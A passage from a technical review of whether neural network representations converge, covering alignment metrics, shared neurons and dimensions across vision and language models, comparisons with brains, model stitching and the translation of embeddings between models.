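| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

So whether the trend continued depends on how one measures capability. Koepke and colleagues emphasize the last four benchmarks because newer models score close to the maximum on the others. They also split a slightly different set of newer models into those with only basic training and those with further training for conversation or reasoning. R² was negative in both groups on all six benchmarks, so the further training doesn't explain the failure.

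Alignment can still be rising when R² is negative. If the line predicts 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three models that actually score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, R² is −54, even though each model scores higher than the last. Curves fitted to RSA and CKA without assuming a straight line are better evidence of a plateau, because they flatten over the range of the newer models.

Among the 19 older models, the trend in the ranking of all pairs remains after correction for chance. Performance on HellaSwag explains 60% of the variation in corrected RSA, and performance on Wikitext explains 69%. The newer models did not continue that trend on any benchmark.

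Herbst and colleagues replied that the captions were the problem. Across 21 language models compared with DINOv3, the correlation between MMLU performance and the ten-neighbour score was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, with or without correction for chance. When they had a language model shorten the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that captions have to be clean and describe what is visible. On DOCCI, the score had a correlation of 0.73 with performance on ARC but no significant correlation with performance on mathematics. They think this is because mathematics draws less on the knowledge that images and text share.

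This reply shows that a trend exists on good captions, but it does not quite answer Koepke and colleagues' question. The 21 models range from early ones such as BLOOMZ to recent ones such as Qwen3, so weak early models could produce much of the correlation. With so few models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could also be due to chance. Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so the trend they found is in coarse agreement. Neither study includes the strongest current models.

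### Whether the surviving agreement is local

Gröger and colleagues based their Aristotelian hypothesis, that local neighbourhoods converge, on each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues object that this is coarse, because ten items are about 1% of the collection. They think the "local" agreement that survived the correction for chance and the "global" agreement that disappeared both reflect the same broad categories.

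The dispute is partly about the word "local", since the nearest 1% is local compared with all pairs but coarse compared with the ten nearest of 15 million. It is also about whether image and text models agree on which inputs are neighbours at every resolution. If they did, their ten-neighbour score would not have fallen in the large collections. The evidence therefore supports the Aristotelian hypothesis only for neighbourhoods of about 1%. Consistent with this limit, Gröger and colleagues themselves found no agreement when they used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs.

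Koepke and colleagues' account does not explain why neighbour agreement rises with capability while CKA hardly does, if both reflect the same structure. Perhaps even weak models share the few large components that dominate CKA, whereas neighbour agreement draws on about 100 dimensions that models acquire more gradually. CKA can also be high even if it hardly rises with capability. Koepke and colleagues measured a corrected CKA of 0.82 with detailed descriptions of the Wikipedia pictures.

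Phillip Isola, who helped propose the Platonic hypothesis, has since co-written a paper that describes the geometry shared across modalities as mainly coarse. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched images with captions without using any known pairs. The researchers grouped each modality's vectors into 30 clusters, matched the clusters by their similarities to one another, and refined the result into a rotation. On average, the true caption then ranked ahead of about 85% of the others, compared with 50% by chance. With CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, it ranked ahead of more than 99.9%. Coarse agreement is therefore enough to link two collections without any known pairs, but usually not enough to find the right caption.

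### Limits that the Platonic hypothesis allows for

Huh and colleagues recognised that agreement may be limited when inputs carry different information, as when touch conveys the shapes in a scene but not its colours. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the limit matters in practice because agreement across modalities stays well below the same-modality ceiling even with detailed descriptions.

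A defender of the hypothesis can also object that only the language models improved. In the check on newer language models, Koepke and colleagues compared them all with the same four DINOv2 vision models, and they concede that a fixed vision model can itself limit alignment. If language and vision models have to improve together for alignment to keep rising, as the 2024 survey suggests, we would expect alignment to level off when only the language models improve.

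The plateau appeared even with the largest DINOv2 model, and pairing that model with the larger OpenLLaMA-13B did not prevent agreement from falling in large collections. But this is a small increase in scale, and Koepke and colleagues leave the joint scaling of vision and language models to future work. The most informative test would measure agreement on the ten nearest neighbours among millions of pictures with detailed captions, as both kinds of model improve. A steady rise towards the same-modality ceiling would favour a common limit. If the score stayed near 0.01 while same-modality pairs kept agreeing, partial overlap would be the better explanation.

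## Which components are shared by all models, by some or by one

Image–text scores below the same-modality ceiling show that representations agree only partly, but not which parts agree. Pairwise scores also can't show whether what models 1 and 2 share is present in model 3. To find out, researchers break each representation into components and look for each component in all the other models.

### Matching single neurons

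The simplest component is a neuron. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and ended up almost equally accurate. They matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, some neurons had a nearly perfect match, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. They concluded that the networks share core features but that each also learns some rare ones that another may lack.

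Two networks can represent the same feature even when a neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues imagine one network that uses six neurons to represent faces and another that uses five. If every neuron must have its own partner, the sixth is matched with an unrelated one, even though both networks represent the same range of faces. They found signs that networks do share groups of features but divide them differently among neurons.

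*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the matching to several models at once. It kept a neuron from an image-generating network only if each of several other vision networks had a neuron that matched it. This test is stricter than comparing models in pairs, but two neurons that match the same generator neuron do not necessarily match each other.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted the neurons shared between models, using language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They treated two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as *N*^α, where *N* is the total number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion shared falls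 by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so the most useful features get their own neurons and the rest are mixed. A larger network uses part of its extra capacity to represent the top features more cleanly, and only part to give more features their own neurons. If the usefulness of the *r*-th feature is proportional to *r*^−β, the number of features with their own neuron grows as *N*^(1/β), which fits the data for β between about 1.4 and 2.

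Each network mixes the remaining features in its own way, so a mixed neuron may have no counterpart in another network even if all its features do. An unshared neuron is therefore weak evidence of an unshared feature. But this explanation assumes that models trained on the same kind of data have the same features in the same order of importance, so it can't be evidence that they do.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 vision models

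Hebart and colleagues avoided matching neurons by decomposing the similarities between photographs. They scored how widespread each component is as follows:

1. Show each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and record its vectors in the last layer before the output.
2. Convert the distance between every two vectors into a similarity between 0 and 1:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−‖*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*‖² / 2σ²)

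where *zᵢ* is the vector for photograph *i*, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

3. Find a table *W* with 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that *WW*ᵀ is as close as possible to *S*. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph has it.
4. Pair the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, one to one, so that the total agreement is as high as possible. The agreement of two dimensions is the squared cosine between their columns.
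5. Average each dimension's agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, and correct for chance by shuffling the photographs. The result is its universality score.

Suppose one dimension has the value 0.8 for a dog and a wolf and 0 for a goldfish, and another has 0.6 for the dog and the goldfish and 0 for the wolf. The similarity of dog and wolf is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.64, and that of dog and goldfish is 0.36. Because no value is negative, a dimension can raise a similarity but never lower it, which makes the dimension easier to interpret as a property that photographs share.

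The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on the same model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the agreement one could expect. Most models had both widely shared and largely model-specific dimensions. Some low scores may come from the one-to-one pairing, because if one model has two dimensions for "animal" and another has one, only one of the two can be paired with it.

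The score is also an average over pairs, so it only partly shows whether all models share a dimension. A dimension would score about 0.5 if half of the other models had it exactly and the rest lacked it, or if all of them had it in a rough form. "Universal" therefore means widespread here. Hebart and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 models, so others could count how many models contain each one.

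### What the universal dimensions encode

To find out what the dimensions mean, Hebart and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. People saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by what they showed, such as animals or food, and sometimes also by appearance. The model-specific dimensions that people could interpret mostly reflected appearance, such as colour or texture.

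The photographs' category labels show that the vision models agree most on broad categories, as image and text models do. Differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of the dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth. Testing on photographs of everyday objects may favour dimensions that separate categories, though.

The universal dimensions do not dominate the models' representations. Hebart and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities. The loss was unrelated to the removed dimension's universality (rank correlation 0.01), so the dimensions that models do not share also make up a substantial part of their representations.

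### Which models have more universal dimensions

Hebart and colleagues also averaged the scores within each model and compared models that differed mainly in one respect:

| What differed | Models compared | Difference in universality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | No reliable relation (correlation 0.08) |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | No reliable relation (rank correlation −0.04) |
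| Architecture | 64 | Not significant, about 7% of the variance |
| Training task, same architecture and images | 23 | Significant, about 60% of the variance |
| Type of training without labels | 10 | Contrastive methods higher, but not significantly |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | Not significant, about 38% of the variance |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 classes | 12 | None found |

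Hebart and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The smaller comparisons are weak evidence for this, because they include only nine or ten models, too few to rule out a large effect. But the training task made a clear difference. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than networks trained on simpler tasks such as removing noise from images. When Hebart and colleagues grouped these networks by type of task, the group averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the whole collection. They attribute the low scores to the narrow training tasks. In another test, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models of the same design trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

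These differences fit the Umwelt hypothesis, according to which models with unusual constraints should share less with other models. But universality depends on which models are in the collection. Most of these 162 models were built for tasks that people find useful. If most had learned to remove noise instead, the noise-removing networks would probably have scored higher.

The lack of a relation between the score and accuracy is only weak evidence against the claim that more capable models are more alike. The score compares each model with all the others, including the worst ones, whereas Huh and colleagues compared strong models with each other. Strong models could still share something that most of the collection lacks.

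### Shared dimensions in the primate brain

If the universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself, brains should have them too. Hebart and colleagues tested this with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better (correlation 0.74), and within each model the more universal half of the dimensions predicted them better than the other half. The more universal halves also better predicted which of three objects people chose as the odd one out, with 42% correct compared with 37% for the other halves and 33% for guessing.

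Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar result with a different method. They split the layers of many vision networks into more than 200,000 principal components in total and tried to predict each component from the activity of every other network in a set. A component's universality was the median correlation between its predicted and actual values on photographs not used to fit the prediction. Because each prediction can combine many neurons, two networks can match even if one uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five. However, the median can hide results from a minority of networks. In a set of 20 networks, a component scores 1 if 10 of the other 19 predict it perfectly, but 0 if only 9 do and the rest fail completely.

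Most components had universality scores close to 0, even among 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights. A small group scored close to 1. Chen and Bonner found that these universal components were much easier to predict from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same photographs. Universal components tend to have more variance, but this explained only part of why they were easier to predict. Cutting each network down to its 10 or even 5 most universal components did not lower its RSA score with the visual cortex. A high RSA score with the brain may therefore reflect agreement on very few components.

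The two studies give different impressions of how much is shared because they count different things. Hebart and colleagues kept only the 50 dimensions that best reproduced a model's similarities, whereas Chen and Bonner kept every component, however little it varied. Some of the small components may also be shared but hard to detect, since the researchers had only 872 photographs to fit and test the predictions. In human brains, at least, some small components are shared. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned different people's brain responses and found shared dimensions across a range of nearly four orders of magnitude.

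Universality alone does not make a component important. Chen and Bonner point out that one could train a set of networks to count red pixels, and the count would be universal in that set. Untrained networks also had universal components, which reflected coarse patterns of brightness and matched the brain poorly. The match between trained networks and brains is better evidence that the shared components capture something about the visual world. However, the networks' human-centred training may have steered them towards what people see. The macaque result is harder to explain this way because the monkeys did not learn from our image labels. Their eyes and brains are much like ours, though.

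### Features shared across language models

Neurons in language models often mix features, so researchers separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of thousands of features and rewrites each of the model's vectors as a combination of a few of them. One way to test which features models share is to train an autoencoder on each model and match the features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features even when only their random starting points differ. An unmatched feature may therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than the language model.

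Ognev and colleagues instead trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. They measured how many models use a feature with

*N*_eff = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄)² / (*n*₁² + *n*₂² + *n*₃² + *n*₄²)

where *n*₁ is the number of tokens on which the first model uses the feature, and so on. The result is 4 if all four models use it equally often, 2 if two models use it equally often and the others never do, and 1 if only one model uses it. Most features were close to 4. The shared dictionary also explained 96.6% as much of the variance as separate dictionaries did.

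Models may use a feature equally often but on different texts. On average, all four models shared about 59 of their 128 strongest features for the same piece of text.

Some of this agreement comes from the training method, which rewards using one model's features to reconstruct the others' vectors. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and added a fifth model from another developer. The frozen features described it as well as a dictionary made for it alone. The dictionary thus extends beyond the original four models, although the researchers still had to train the translation into and out of it. Scores for how a feature relates to a model's inputs and outputs correlated only moderately across models, at 0.52 and 0.48. The models may represent the same feature but use it differently, so Ognev and colleagues call the functional agreement partial.

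*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also trained one dictionary on four language models. For 590 of the dictionary's 32,768 features, it listed the inputs that activated the feature most strongly in each model and compared the lists. The median overlap, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.57, which is substantial but well below what we would expect if each feature were the same in every model.

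Counting the features that only one model has is harder. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs two sets of vectors from one dictionary, with a separate direction for each set. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared stages in the training of language models, describes the usual way to sort its features. It compares the lengths of a feature's two directions:

*r* = ‖*d*_B‖ / (‖*d*_A‖ + ‖*d*_B‖)

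A value near 0.5 means that A and B share the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one of them has it. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found no exclusive features with two common ways of limiting how many features are active, even when the vectors came from different layers or stages of training. A count of zero may therefore be due more to the crosscoder than to the models.

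### Differences between species and between people

The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that some unshared components are adaptations. Bosch and colleagues support it with examples from biology. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor, whereas people have three. Migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. These differences are useful to the animals, so they are not noise. However, the animals also receive different information, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits agreement.

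Differences between systems that receive the same information are a better test. Bosch and colleagues mention a famous photograph of a dress in which people saw different colours. They also cite evidence that people represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones, and that learning to read or playing a lot of Pokémon can create specialized brain regions. These differences are systematic because they depend on experience, but they are compatible with a large shared component. A reader and a non-reader may still represent most other objects in the same way.

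Bosch and colleagues also point out that most standard vision networks rely more on texture to recognize objects, whereas people rely more on shape. This difference might come from training conditions or from a failure to learn the better solution, but we can't tell which from this finding alone. Missing information in the picture can't explain it, because a network and a person can look at the same photograph.

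### Predicting brains from models and models from brains

Most comparisons of models with brains go in one direction, from model to brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies, 22 of which fitted a linear map from a language model's vectors to brain activity and tested how well it predicted new activity. The review concludes that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, since larger and better models tend to predict brain activity better.

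The reviewed studies disagree about how much model size and training improve predictions of brain activity. One found that predictions improve with the logarithm of model size. Another found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when it compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width. Wider vectors give a linear map more features to use, so this resembles the effect of width on CKA. A third found that models trained on 100 million words predicted the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Training on instructions improved predictions by 6% on average in one study, but had no significant benefit in another that controlled for model size.

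Mineault argues that vision models and brains are not converging. Networks explain only about half of the variance in neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex, and this figure has hardly changed in ten years. Among networks with more than about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate ones tend to predict this activity less well. This would be surprising if better vision always moved networks towards a representation that brains also approximate.

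Predicting brain activity from a model can't reveal what the model represents that the brain doesn't, because the linear map can ignore it. Mineault also describes a study by Muzellec and Kar that reversed the prediction. Brain activity predicted the networks' units less well than the networks predicted brain activity, and some units could not be predicted from the brain at all. Part of this asymmetry may come from recording only a small sample of a brain's neurons. Mineault interprets it to mean that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. He reconciles this with Chen and Bonner's result by noting that RSA emphasizes the few directions with the most variance, so the many low-variance dimensions that only networks have barely affect it.

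### Whether an unshared component is an error

Under the Anna Karenina scenario, any difference between a good model and other good models is a remaining flaw. Bosch and colleagues object that such a difference may be the best solution to the model's own problem. A network that recognizes dog breeds and one that detects tumours need different features, and lacking the other's features does not make either network's model of the world worse.

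Before treating a component as unshared, researchers should check that it isn't a different mixture of shared ones, for example by predicting it from all the other model's neurons together. They should also compare the network with its untrained version, because Chen and Bonner suggest that many idiosyncratic components may be left over from the random starting weights. If a component was there before training and removing it makes no difference, it is neither a useful adaptation nor a failed representation of something.

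The most direct test of usefulness is to remove the component and measure how much worse the model does its task on new inputs, compared with removing a shared component of similar variance. *Crosscoding Through Time* does something similar for language models by estimating how the output would change if a feature were zero. Hebart and colleagues measured how much components contribute to similarity, but this can't replace the test, because a component can affect many distances without affecting any answer. Conversely, the networks Lampinen and colleagues trained relied on a signal that made up only about 5% of the variance. Usefulness also doesn't depend on whether people can interpret the component, since a network may use a pattern we have no word for.

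A component that passes this test can still be brittle, meaning that it helps with ordinary photographs but fails when somebody changes the pixels slightly. Muzellec and Kar found that brain activity predicts a network's units better if the network has trained on such altered images. Mineault takes this as evidence that some of the dimensions brains lack are brittle. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the removal test on altered images and on photographs from other sources.

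To support the Umwelt hypothesis in particular, the component should also reappear when researchers train new networks under the same conditions. Many components would probably fail this test. Chen and Bonner's 20 networks had the same architecture, task and training images, yet most of their components were idiosyncratic. The constraints that Bosch and colleagues emphasize were identical across these networks, so those constraints can't explain the differences.

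An experiment by Dravid and colleagues is limited evidence that unshared components can carry useful information. They used single neurons of a language model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages, then trained GPT-2 further on each neuron's selection. They measured how badly GPT-2 predicted new JavaScript afterward, so lower scores are better. The score was 3.59 after training on a random selection, 3.23 with an unshared neuron and 3.02 with a shared one. Researchers would have to switch off each neuron to find out whether the original model needs it.

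## Tests of whether one network can use another's representation

Researchers can test directly whether one network can use another's representation, which a similarity score doesn't show. They take a representation from one network, the sender, convert it with a simple map, and feed it into the later layers of another network, the receiver. If the receiver still performs its task, the two representations are interchangeable for that task, at least through that map.

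These tests differ from CKA because the receiver's answers determine which features count, whereas CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most. The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained relied on a signal that made up only about 5% of the variance. A map that lost this signal would barely change CKA but would make the receiver's answers to the hard question much worse. Differences that the receiver doesn't use don't affect the test.

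The result also depends on the kind of map allowed. A linear map can turn the stretched copy of our four animals back into the original, which no rotation can do. The two are therefore interchangeable through a linear map, even though their CKA is only 0.35. If the map is a large neural network, it could learn to solve the whole task itself, and success would then be weak evidence about the sender's representation.

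### Stitching two halves of different networks

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced this kind of test in 2015, and it became known as stitching. Let *A*(*x*) be what the sender has computed from input *x* up to some layer, and let *B* be the receiver's layers after that point. The stitched network is

*B*(*s*(*A*(*x*)))

where *s* is the map, called the stitch. Researchers freeze both halves and train only *s*. *Back into Plato's Cave* recounts that Lenc and Vedaldi found early layers of image classifiers more interchangeable than later ones.

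In 2021 Bansal and colleagues, who also described the Anna Karenina scenario, revived stitching as a way to compare representations. They limited the stitch to little more than a linear map, applied identically at every position in the image. They counted two networks as compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver alone, and argued that networks of the same design with very different internal representations would fail this test.

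*Model Stitching*, a follow-up from 2023, found that many more layers were compatible than expected. The usual view is that a classifier discards detail from layer to layer and that a stitch can't restore it, which would make each layer compatible with only a few nearby layers. Either the networks keep more detail than people thought, or a stitch can connect representations that are not alike, which would make stitching weaker evidence of similarity.

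*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two networks' kernels limits the error after stitching, so networks with sufficiently similar kernels should stitch well. The result doesn't imply that networks which stitch well have similar kernels.

### Describing each input by its similarity to a few others

Moschella and colleagues proposed a method, called relative representations, that avoids fitting a map. They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

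*r*(*x*) = (cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*aₙ*)))

Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves these cosines unchanged. If two networks differ only in those ways, their relative representations are identical, so a receiver trained on one works on the other without further training. Moschella and colleagues used this idea to connect autoencoders trained from different random weights.

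Matching can fail when the kernels differ, as it does for the photographs and captions from the beginning. With the wolf and the jellyfish as anchors, the photographed dog has coordinates (0.94, −0.50) and the photographed cat has (0.87, 0.34). The dog's caption, at (0.64, −0.50), is correctly matched to the photographed dog because it is closer to the dog than to the cat. But the cat's caption, at (0.87, −0.17), is also closer to the photographed dog, so it is matched to the wrong photograph. The method still needs paired examples because somebody has to know which photograph and caption show the same anchor.

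More anchors should help if the kernels broadly agree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes Aho and colleagues' simulation of word learning, which uses the same principle. Given two new words and two new images, the simulated learner chose the pairing that best fitted the similarities to words it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known words and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

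### Stitching networks that rely on different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that, for example, every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. They trained one network to classify by shape, using digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to classify by colour, using images in which the digit was random. They stitched the colour network into the shape network. On images where colour and shape agreed, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five layers tested.

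The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain patches of colour with no digit, and a receiver trained only on grey digits. The stitch learned to make the receiver classify red patches as 0, green ones as 1, and so on. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with about 99% for the receiver on grey digits.

Smith and colleagues also ran the stitching test without a sender. They drew ten random vectors, one for each digit, and added noise to each to make thousands of examples. These passed the test too, but accuracy fell when more noise made the clusters overlap. They infer that stitching succeeds mainly because the sender sorts its inputs into well-separated clusters, regardless of what the clusters represent.

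A linear map plus a constant can send *d* + 1 points in general position in a *d*-dimensional space to any chosen targets. For a layer with hundreds of neurons, such a map therefore has far more freedom than it needs to send ten cluster centres to the positions the receiving network uses for the ten digits. Testing on new images from the same ten classes isn't informative, because they fall into the same clusters. A test becomes informative when the map has to work for classes or facts that weren't used to fit it.

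Restricting the map to a rotation makes the test stricter, since a rotation can't change the distances between the class centres. But the test still isn't strict enough with only ten classes, because if both networks place the centres about equally far apart, a rotation can match them in any order.

Results on larger networks were less uniform. The table shows how often the stitched network's top answer was correct, depending on where the researchers inserted the stitch:

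| Sender and receiver | Earliest point | Third of six points | Just before the output | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters to an ImageNet classifier | 5% | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten-class photographs to a birdsong classifier | 15% | 25% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet classifier to one trained on stylized images | 58% | 62% | 74% | 56% |
| Classifier trained on stylized images to an ImageNet classifier | 11% | 18% | 49% | 76% |

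The stylized images have misleading textures, so a network has to rely on shape. The stitched network beat the birdsong classifier's own accuracy only when almost nothing of that classifier remained, which makes the birdsong result less surprising. Stitching into early layers is a harder test, but as Smith and colleagues point out, its failures are hard to interpret because a suitable map may exist that training did not find.

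Other researchers have proposed stricter versions of the test. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways to fit the map. Task loss matching, used in the experiments above, trains the map until the stitched network gives the right answers. Direct matching fits the map to reproduce the receiver's own representation of the same input. It wouldn't turn a red patch into a 0, because the receiver doesn't represent a red patch as a 0. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a successful stitch can also ignore natural variation in the receiver's representations. For example, a stitch trained by task loss matching can send every red patch to one typical 0, even though real 0s vary.

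*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues instead that the false positives occur because ordinary stitching does not account for which changes to an input each network ignores. For example, a network that classifies coloured digits by colour ignores a change of digit, while one that classifies them by shape does not. Stitching that accounts for these differences could tell such networks apart.

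### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

Every map described so far needed either labels or pairs of vectors for the same input. Jha and colleagues tried to translate vectors from one text-embedding model into the space of another using neither. A text-embedding model turns a passage into one vector so that a computer can search for passages with similar meanings.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, call their method vec2vec. It consists of small neural networks that convert each model's vectors into a common space and back out into either model's space. Training combines four requirements:

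1. *Indistinguishability*: other networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
2. *Reconstruction*: a vector that enters the common space and returns to its own model's space should come back unchanged.
3. *Cycle consistency*: a vector translated into the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged.
4. *Preserved geometry*: the inner products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

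Vectors can be translated from one model to another without matched examples if the two clouds of vectors have the same irregular shape, because then there is only one good way to lay one over the other. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they translated a new passage's vector and looked for the closest of 8,192 vectors from the other model. They did this for all 20 directed pairs of five models.

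Six of those pairs are uninformative because the closest vector was correct at least 99% of the time without translation. These pairs involve three models built on the same earlier network, BERT. For the other 14 pairs, almost no matches were correct without translation, while 82–100% were correct with vec2vec. This is strong evidence that separately developed text models share geometry, and a map that relies on known matches can't explain the result.

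The translator did much worse on medical records. When it translated vectors from the model Granite to the model GTR, the closest GTR vector was the correct one 60% of the time, compared with 99% on ordinary questions and answers. From GTR to E5, accuracy was 1%, compared with 84%. Medical records may be harder because the translator had not trained on medical text, or because the records resemble one another, so telling them apart requires the models' representations to match in finer detail. Training a translator on medical records would help distinguish these explanations.

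The paper also reports the cosine similarity between a translation and its target, but this measure does not reveal this failure. For translations from GTR to E5, it was 0.83 on ordinary text and 0.82 on medical records. A simpler matching method that did hardly better than chance also reached 0.83. E5's vectors apparently lie so close together that nearly any plausible vector is similar to the right one.

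The scores also come from the best of several training runs, because this kind of training is unstable. The translators are neural networks, so their success doesn't show that a linear map would be enough, although *mini-vec2vec* (2025) follows up the work with linear transformations.

Jha and colleagues present the results as support for their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models with the same objective and modality converge to a universal space that can be learned without paired data. This goes further than the original hypothesis by requiring a working translator, but it doesn't cover models with different modalities or objectives. They trained each translator on one pair of models, so the results don't show that all five models share one space.

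### Matching images to words without any labels

Schnaus and colleagues tried a similar test across modalities in 2025, the year before their clustering method. Given the similarities among some images and the similarities among some words, they looked for the pairing that makes the two tables agree best. In its basic form, this means finding the order π of the words that maximizes

Σ *K*_img(*i*, *j*) *K*_text(π(*i*), π(*j*))

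over all pairs of items. The invented kernels from the beginning show how this can go wrong. The correct pairing scores 2.09. If we give the wolf the cat's caption and the cat the wolf's, the score rises to 2.44, and the two tables match exactly. The method would therefore return the wrong answer, and nothing in the tables would reveal the error.

According to Ramidi and Scharp, Schnaus and colleagues matched ten classes with up to 100% accuracy. Ten classes can be ordered in only about 3.6 million ways, so a computer can check them all. Schnaus and colleagues also built a classifier for CIFAR-10 that used no labelled pairs and was correct 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp take results like these as evidence of structural alignment between modalities strong enough to be useful.

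However, ten classes is a small number, and 100% was the best result, not the typical one. *Back into Plato's Cave* notes that these experiments used only small datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have a hundred classes each, and argues that such matching doesn't scale to realistic data. A hundred classes can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, so a poor result could also mean that the search missed the best pairing. The later clustering method matched individual photographs and captions, but only coarsely.

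### Replacing Germany with France

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng and colleagues tested whether one language model can use another's representation of a fact's subject. They chose factual recall because earlier research suggests that it works like looking something up under a key. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", early and middle layers build up a vector at the word "Germany", and later layers use it to retrieve "Berlin". The experiment replaces the key and leaves the retrieval to the receiver:

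1. Run the sender on a prompt about France and take its vector at the word "France" from a chosen layer.
2. Convert this vector with a rotation and one change of scale.
3. Run the receiver on the prompt about Germany, put the converted vector in place of its own vector at "Germany", and let the later layers continue.
4. Count the transfer as successful if the receiver answers "Paris".

The conversion is

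*ẑ*_B = μ_B + *sR*(*z*_A − μ_A)

where *z*_A is the sender's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, *R* is the rotation that best aligns their keys, and *s* is the ratio of their overall spreads. (If the models differ in width, *R* also has to add or drop dimensions.) Cheng and colleagues fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall, and used separate facts to choose the layers. The test facts were about subjects the map had never seen, so a map that had merely learned where to send familiar clusters would fail.

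The study used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and 8,800 facts about 16 kinds of relation, such as capitals and authors. Across 20 directed pairs of models, accuracy ranged from 34% to 46%, with a median of 41%. Accuracy never exceeded 2.2% with random rotations or rotations fitted to shuffled facts.

Even the receiver's own vector produced the intended answer in a median of only 55% of cases, perhaps because other parts of the network still carry information about Germany. Relative to that baseline, a vector from another model works about three-quarters as well.

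Pairs of models from the same family, which have more in common, don't seem to account for much of this success. The median was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the 11 pairs across families.

Cheng and colleagues also compared their map with alternatives:

| Alternative map | Pairs where it was better | No clear difference | Pairs where it was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map (ridge regression) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
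| The same, with its output rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation after equalizing the variance in all directions | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| The same rotation with a least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

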